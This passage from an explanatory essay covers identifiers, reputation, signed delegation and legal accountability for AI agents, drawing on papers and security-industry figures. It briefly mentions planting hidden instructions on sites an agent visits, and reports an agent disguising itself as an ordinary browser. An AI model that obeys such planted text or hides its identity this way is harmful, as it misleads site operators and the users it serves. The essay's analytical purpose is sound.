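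A registry could apply the milder rule by starting a new score for each version and keeping the old scores visible. Customers of invoice-checker would see 200 good ratings for the old version and none for the new one. The rule depends on operators reporting upgrades honestly, since a customer who reaches an agent over the internet can't see its model or instructions. It also gives operators a reason not to report small upgrades, because each reported upgrade starts with no ratings.

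### The case for identifiers that last

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that plane's maintenance and incident records. The ID belongs to an instance, roughly a single chat session, and can include past incidents, safety certificates and a link to the instance that created it. If one agent starts hundreds of others to run an influence campaign, an investigator could follow the links back to the first. The ID is useful only if nobody can alter it in transit, forge its issuer's signature, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. The paper prioritizes IDs for agents that handle money or contact real people. Payment services could slow requests without an ID, but would still accept them.

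Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026) argue in *TessIndex* for permanent identity on commercial grounds. Customers come to trust an agent over time, and the agent can build up a reputation, a transaction history and a market value only if these stay with one identity. TessIndex gives each agent a random 96-bit identifier and a blockchain token that permanently records its creator. A full name, such as `a2a://portfolio-manager-agent.dxc5f73847t001q228d.token_swap.v0.0.1`, contains a readable name, the identifier, a capability and a version. The name resolves only after the agent passes tests of its claimed abilities.

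This design would keep invoice-checker's history in one place and make version changes visible. It does less against squatters. TessIndex checks that names are unique by comparing hashes, and the hashes of paypal and paypa1 are unrelated, so the check stops exact copies but not lookalikes. A random identifier also does not limit how many agents one creator can register. TessIndex also plans tradable tokens whose value depends on how well an agent performs, which would give the agent's creator a stronger incentive to avoid bad conduct but also to fake performance figures.

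Lawyers have proposed registering agents together with someone responsible for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by Werbach, modelled on company law. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record the agent's function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy, and would offer deployers legal protections in return. The European Union already requires registration for a narrow class of high-risk AI systems.

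Signed delegation connects an agent to its principal for one task. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a shop should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has permitted this action.

Suppose Maria lets an assistant spend up to $800 on a trip, and the assistant asks a second agent to book a hotel for at most $300. Under the protocol in *HDP* (2026), a token records Maria, the permission she gave and the current session. Each agent in the chain adds a signed entry, and the hotel can check the whole chain with a public key. Each step should narrow the permission, so the second agent cannot spend the other $500. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use for verifying chains of more than one step.

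According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the user sign a mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and a Visa protocol authenticates agents to merchants. The paper proposes checking an agent against the same company record that limits what employees may approve, then issuing a permission that works only once.

### The case for identifiers that don't

A permanent identifier links activities that its holder may want to keep apart. If a company's purchasing agent always pays from one address on a public blockchain, a competitor can list the company's suppliers and see when it drops one. Using a new address for each payment makes this much harder. In their 2025 paper on infrastructure, Chan and colleagues also warn that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that an attacker who learns which sites a valuable agent visits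 could plant hidden instructions there.

Many agents do not exist long enough to need a name. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that asks Claude to speed up its internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models, and the job takes twenty minutes. A rating of any one copy would be useless because nobody will hire it again. A real deployment may run thousands of processes from one configuration at once.

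Long-lived keys are also more attractive to thieves. Someone who steals invoice-checker's key can exploit its score of 96 until the theft is noticed, while a key that expires after an hour is useful for an hour at most. Short-lived keys help less if the thief controls the machine, because it can keep requesting new ones.

Free identifiers also let newcomers in. A student with a good agent and no company can start work today, although wary customers will make the student earn their trust. A rule that every agent needs a registered company behind it would shut out some honest people who could otherwise have earned that trust.

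The arguments for disposable identifiers concern what outsiders can see, how long a key works and who may join. They are compatible with a principal who can be found when necessary, and several designs try to combine disposable identifiers with such a principal.

### Temporary keys from a lasting principal

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of identifier is to give the principal a lasting one and have it certify a temporary key for each agent or job. If someone steals a key, the principal can revoke it and keep its reputation. npm's trusted publishing already works this way for releases, and ANS ties an agent's certificates to a domain. Most companies have not got this far with agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, 45.6% run them on shared keys, and the rest let them use employees' logins.

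But if the company signs every key, each customer can see the company's name, and customers who share information can link its dealings. The company can hide its identity only if someone else vouches for the keys.

### Proof that a person exists

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a credential that shows a service that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one, as in Friedman and Resnick's scheme for once-only identifiers. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, applies the idea to websites, using the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents:

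1. The person's wallet shows government identity data to an issuer.
2. The issuer signs a limited number of tokens without seeing them, using a blind signature.
3. The browser spends one token at each site that asks. The site learns only that an issuer it trusts signed the token.

A program may use the person's tokens within the same quota, so the credential can cover an agent as well as a human reader without showing the site which one is visiting.

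The quota limits Sybil identities but does not end them, because people can rent out their quotas. If each person may appear at a site five times a day, someone who rents the quotas of 1,000 people can appear as 5,000 visitors a day. Users of Idena, a network that tested whether its members were human, have rented out their keys. The limit also depends on wallets allowing each person only one pseudonym at the issuer. Porcelli describes a design, not a running service, and the EU's rules on registering the parties that may query a wallet do not apply until 24 December 2026.

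A site that receives these tokens cannot recognise a returning visitor, so it cannot ban one. Porcelli's ideal version would give each person a single pseudonym at each site for a fixed period, long enough for the site to refuse somebody who misbehaves. The tools for this are not ready to deploy.

### Names that only a legal authority can uncover

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese state system that hides a principal's name from all businesses but lets legal authorities recover it. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity and gives the State Information Center, another state body, only a reference number. The centre links that number to the agent's key and issues a credential showing that the agent has a verified principal. To identify the principal, a legal authority must compel the centre to give up the number and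 then compel the ministry to match it to a name. This is much harder than identifying a domain holder under the UDRP, where a company only has to file a complaint.

The barrier is procedural rather than mathematical. He et al. accept that a state able to compel both bodies can identify anyone. Three of the four authors work for state bodies that take part in the system. The paper predates the system's planned launch in the third quarter of 2026, so it reports no results from use.

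Joining is voluntary, and the system has gaps even for those who join. When sub-agents share their parent's key, a trace leads only to the group, not to the agent that acted. A criminal can also pay someone else to be the principal on record, and that person could add many agents because the system checks each person's identity only once.

*China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) reports a broader set of rules, seven national standards that cover how agents identify themselves and find one another. Where people distrust the state more than they distrust companies, a private intermediary could hold the names instead, much as internet providers hold customer records that investigators can request. Chan and colleagues suggest this but leave open who could ask for a name and on what grounds.

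### Who checks the name on a web request?

All these designs depend on somebody checking the identifier. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether such systems would work at scale. On the ordinary web, a program usually identifies itself with a line of text that it can set to anything.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports figures from the security company Cequence. During one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent. All of them were failed sign-in attempts by attackers testing stolen passwords in bulk. They outnumbered the genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week by about three to two.

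Cequence also found the reverse, a new personal agent posing as an ordinary desktop browser. In September it began visiting a telecom company's site, where it signed in, read bills and put devices in shopping carts. Within three weeks it was sending at least 19,000 requests a day. A browser update exposed it, because nearly all of its traffic moved to the new version in about 48 hours, while the company's customers took two weeks.

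A signature can expose a visitor using another agent's name. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes Web Bot Auth, in which a site checks the signature on a request against a registered public key. If the genuine agent had signed its requests, the marketplace could have refused every unsigned visit under that name. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only ChatGPT Agent, of the 30 agents it covers, signed its requests. Seven published stable names and network addresses that a site could check, while six presented themselves as a Chrome-like browser. The signing protocol was still an IETF draft when *terms.txt* (2026) cited it.

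Signing is voluntary, and *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that it cannot help with agents that choose not to identify themselves. A valid signature does not prove that an AI is present, because an ordinary script can use the same key. It also proves nothing about the user, who might have told a genuine agent to try stolen passwords.

*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) offers anecdotal evidence that suggests why an honest agent might not bother to identify itself. In it, the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced two emails whose senders described themselves as autonomous AI agents. Either sender could have been a person, and Schneier did not vouch for what they wrote.

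The first sender had a server, a wallet with $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It wrote that identity checks blocked it "zero times in twenty hours", because CAPTCHAs, blocked network addresses and minimum account ages stopped it first. Sites refused it the same way whether or not it declared itself an AI. A task market for agents accepted a key the sender had created 30 seconds earlier, but the only task that could pay out before the deadline required a $13.27 stake to compete for $10.50. If the story is accurate, anyone could enter that market under a new name, and the stake served as an entry fee.

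Cequence advises sites to ignore a visitor's name and judge its behaviour. A site would treat a visitor that fails to sign in 400,000 times as an attacker, whatever it calls itself, and would reserve extra checks for payments and account changes. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% only read pages or compared products, so the extra checks would affect about one visit in seven. Cequence sells this kind of monitoring, but the advice is sensible for a site that has no reliable way to verify names. It is less useful to a customer choosing an agent, who has to decide before seeing how it behaves.

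### Four services called accountability

People who ask for accountable agents may want any of four services, and each of them needs the identifier to stay with something different.

| Service | What the identifier must stay with | Can a score provide it? | Does it need a reachable legal person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a returning party | Whoever holds the key | No score needed, since the key is enough | No |
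| Predicting conduct | The model, instructions, tools and operator | Yes, if the ratings are honest and the agent has not changed | No |
| Excluding an offender | A party that cannot get another identifier | Only by making customers wary of all newcomers | No, but someone must limit each person to one identifier |
| Making someone pay | Money or property | No | Yes, for any loss larger than a bond |

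Recognizing a returning agent requires the least identifying information. A customer can tell that today's invoice-checking agent has the same key as last month's without knowing anyone's name, and a separate pseudonym for each customer would work just as well. However, the customer cannot tell from the key whether it has been sold or stolen.

A reputation score is meant to predict how well an agent will perform. The prediction fails if the ratings are false, as many on ERC-8004 appear to be, or if the operator has replaced the system that customers rated. Knowing the operator's legal name adds little to the prediction, since a well-known company can also install a worse model.

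Bans on agents are hard to enforce because the owner can return under a new identifier. A credential issued only once per person, with a stable pseudonym, could keep the owner out without revealing their name, as long as they can't rent someone else's credential.

A score cannot compensate a customer who has been cheated. If the new owner of invoice-checker takes a $1,000 prepayment and disappears, a rating of zero warns the next customer but does not return the money. He et al. argue that a victim has a remedy only if the harmful act can be reliably traced to a specific legal person. That is true of lawsuits, but a bond or an escrow account can also repay a customer, up to the amount that the operator has locked away.

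### What a customer can claim in court

AI agents are not legal persons, so a customer has to sue somebody behind the agent. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk but does not settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its delegated authority.

Older rules may fill part of the gap. Arbel and colleagues cite the American law of agency, under which a principal can be liable for harmful acts that it authorised or later approved, and for carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent. Courts would have to extend these rules from human agents to software. A signed delegation would be useful evidence. If the second agent in Maria's chain booked a $2,000 suite, the token would show that she had allowed $800 in all and that the agent had authority to spend only $300. The hotel's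 claim against her would be weaker because it could have read those limits before accepting the booking.

Sometimes the payment system identifies the principal better than the registry does. American banks must verify their customers' identities, so a payment into a bank account leaves a record of a person or company, whereas anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet in seconds. Arbel and colleagues point out that even a known principal may be abroad, dead, bankrupt or hard to find.

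Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", run by AI agents and owned by identifiable humans. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, and its acts would count in law only with its digital certificate. If invoice-checker were an A-corp, a change of model would not affect a customer's claim, because the claim would be against the company's assets. Arbel and colleagues also expect the agents in charge to guard those assets, since they need money and computing power to pursue their goals. The agents would then have something to lose even when a careful owner could not have foreseen the harm.

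The prediction assumes that agents' goals are stable enough for them to respond to a fine, which is still uncertain. Recovering money depends on fewer theoretical assumptions, but an A-corp with an empty account would be no more use to a cheated customer than an ordinary shell company. The law would therefore also have to require minimum capital or insurance.
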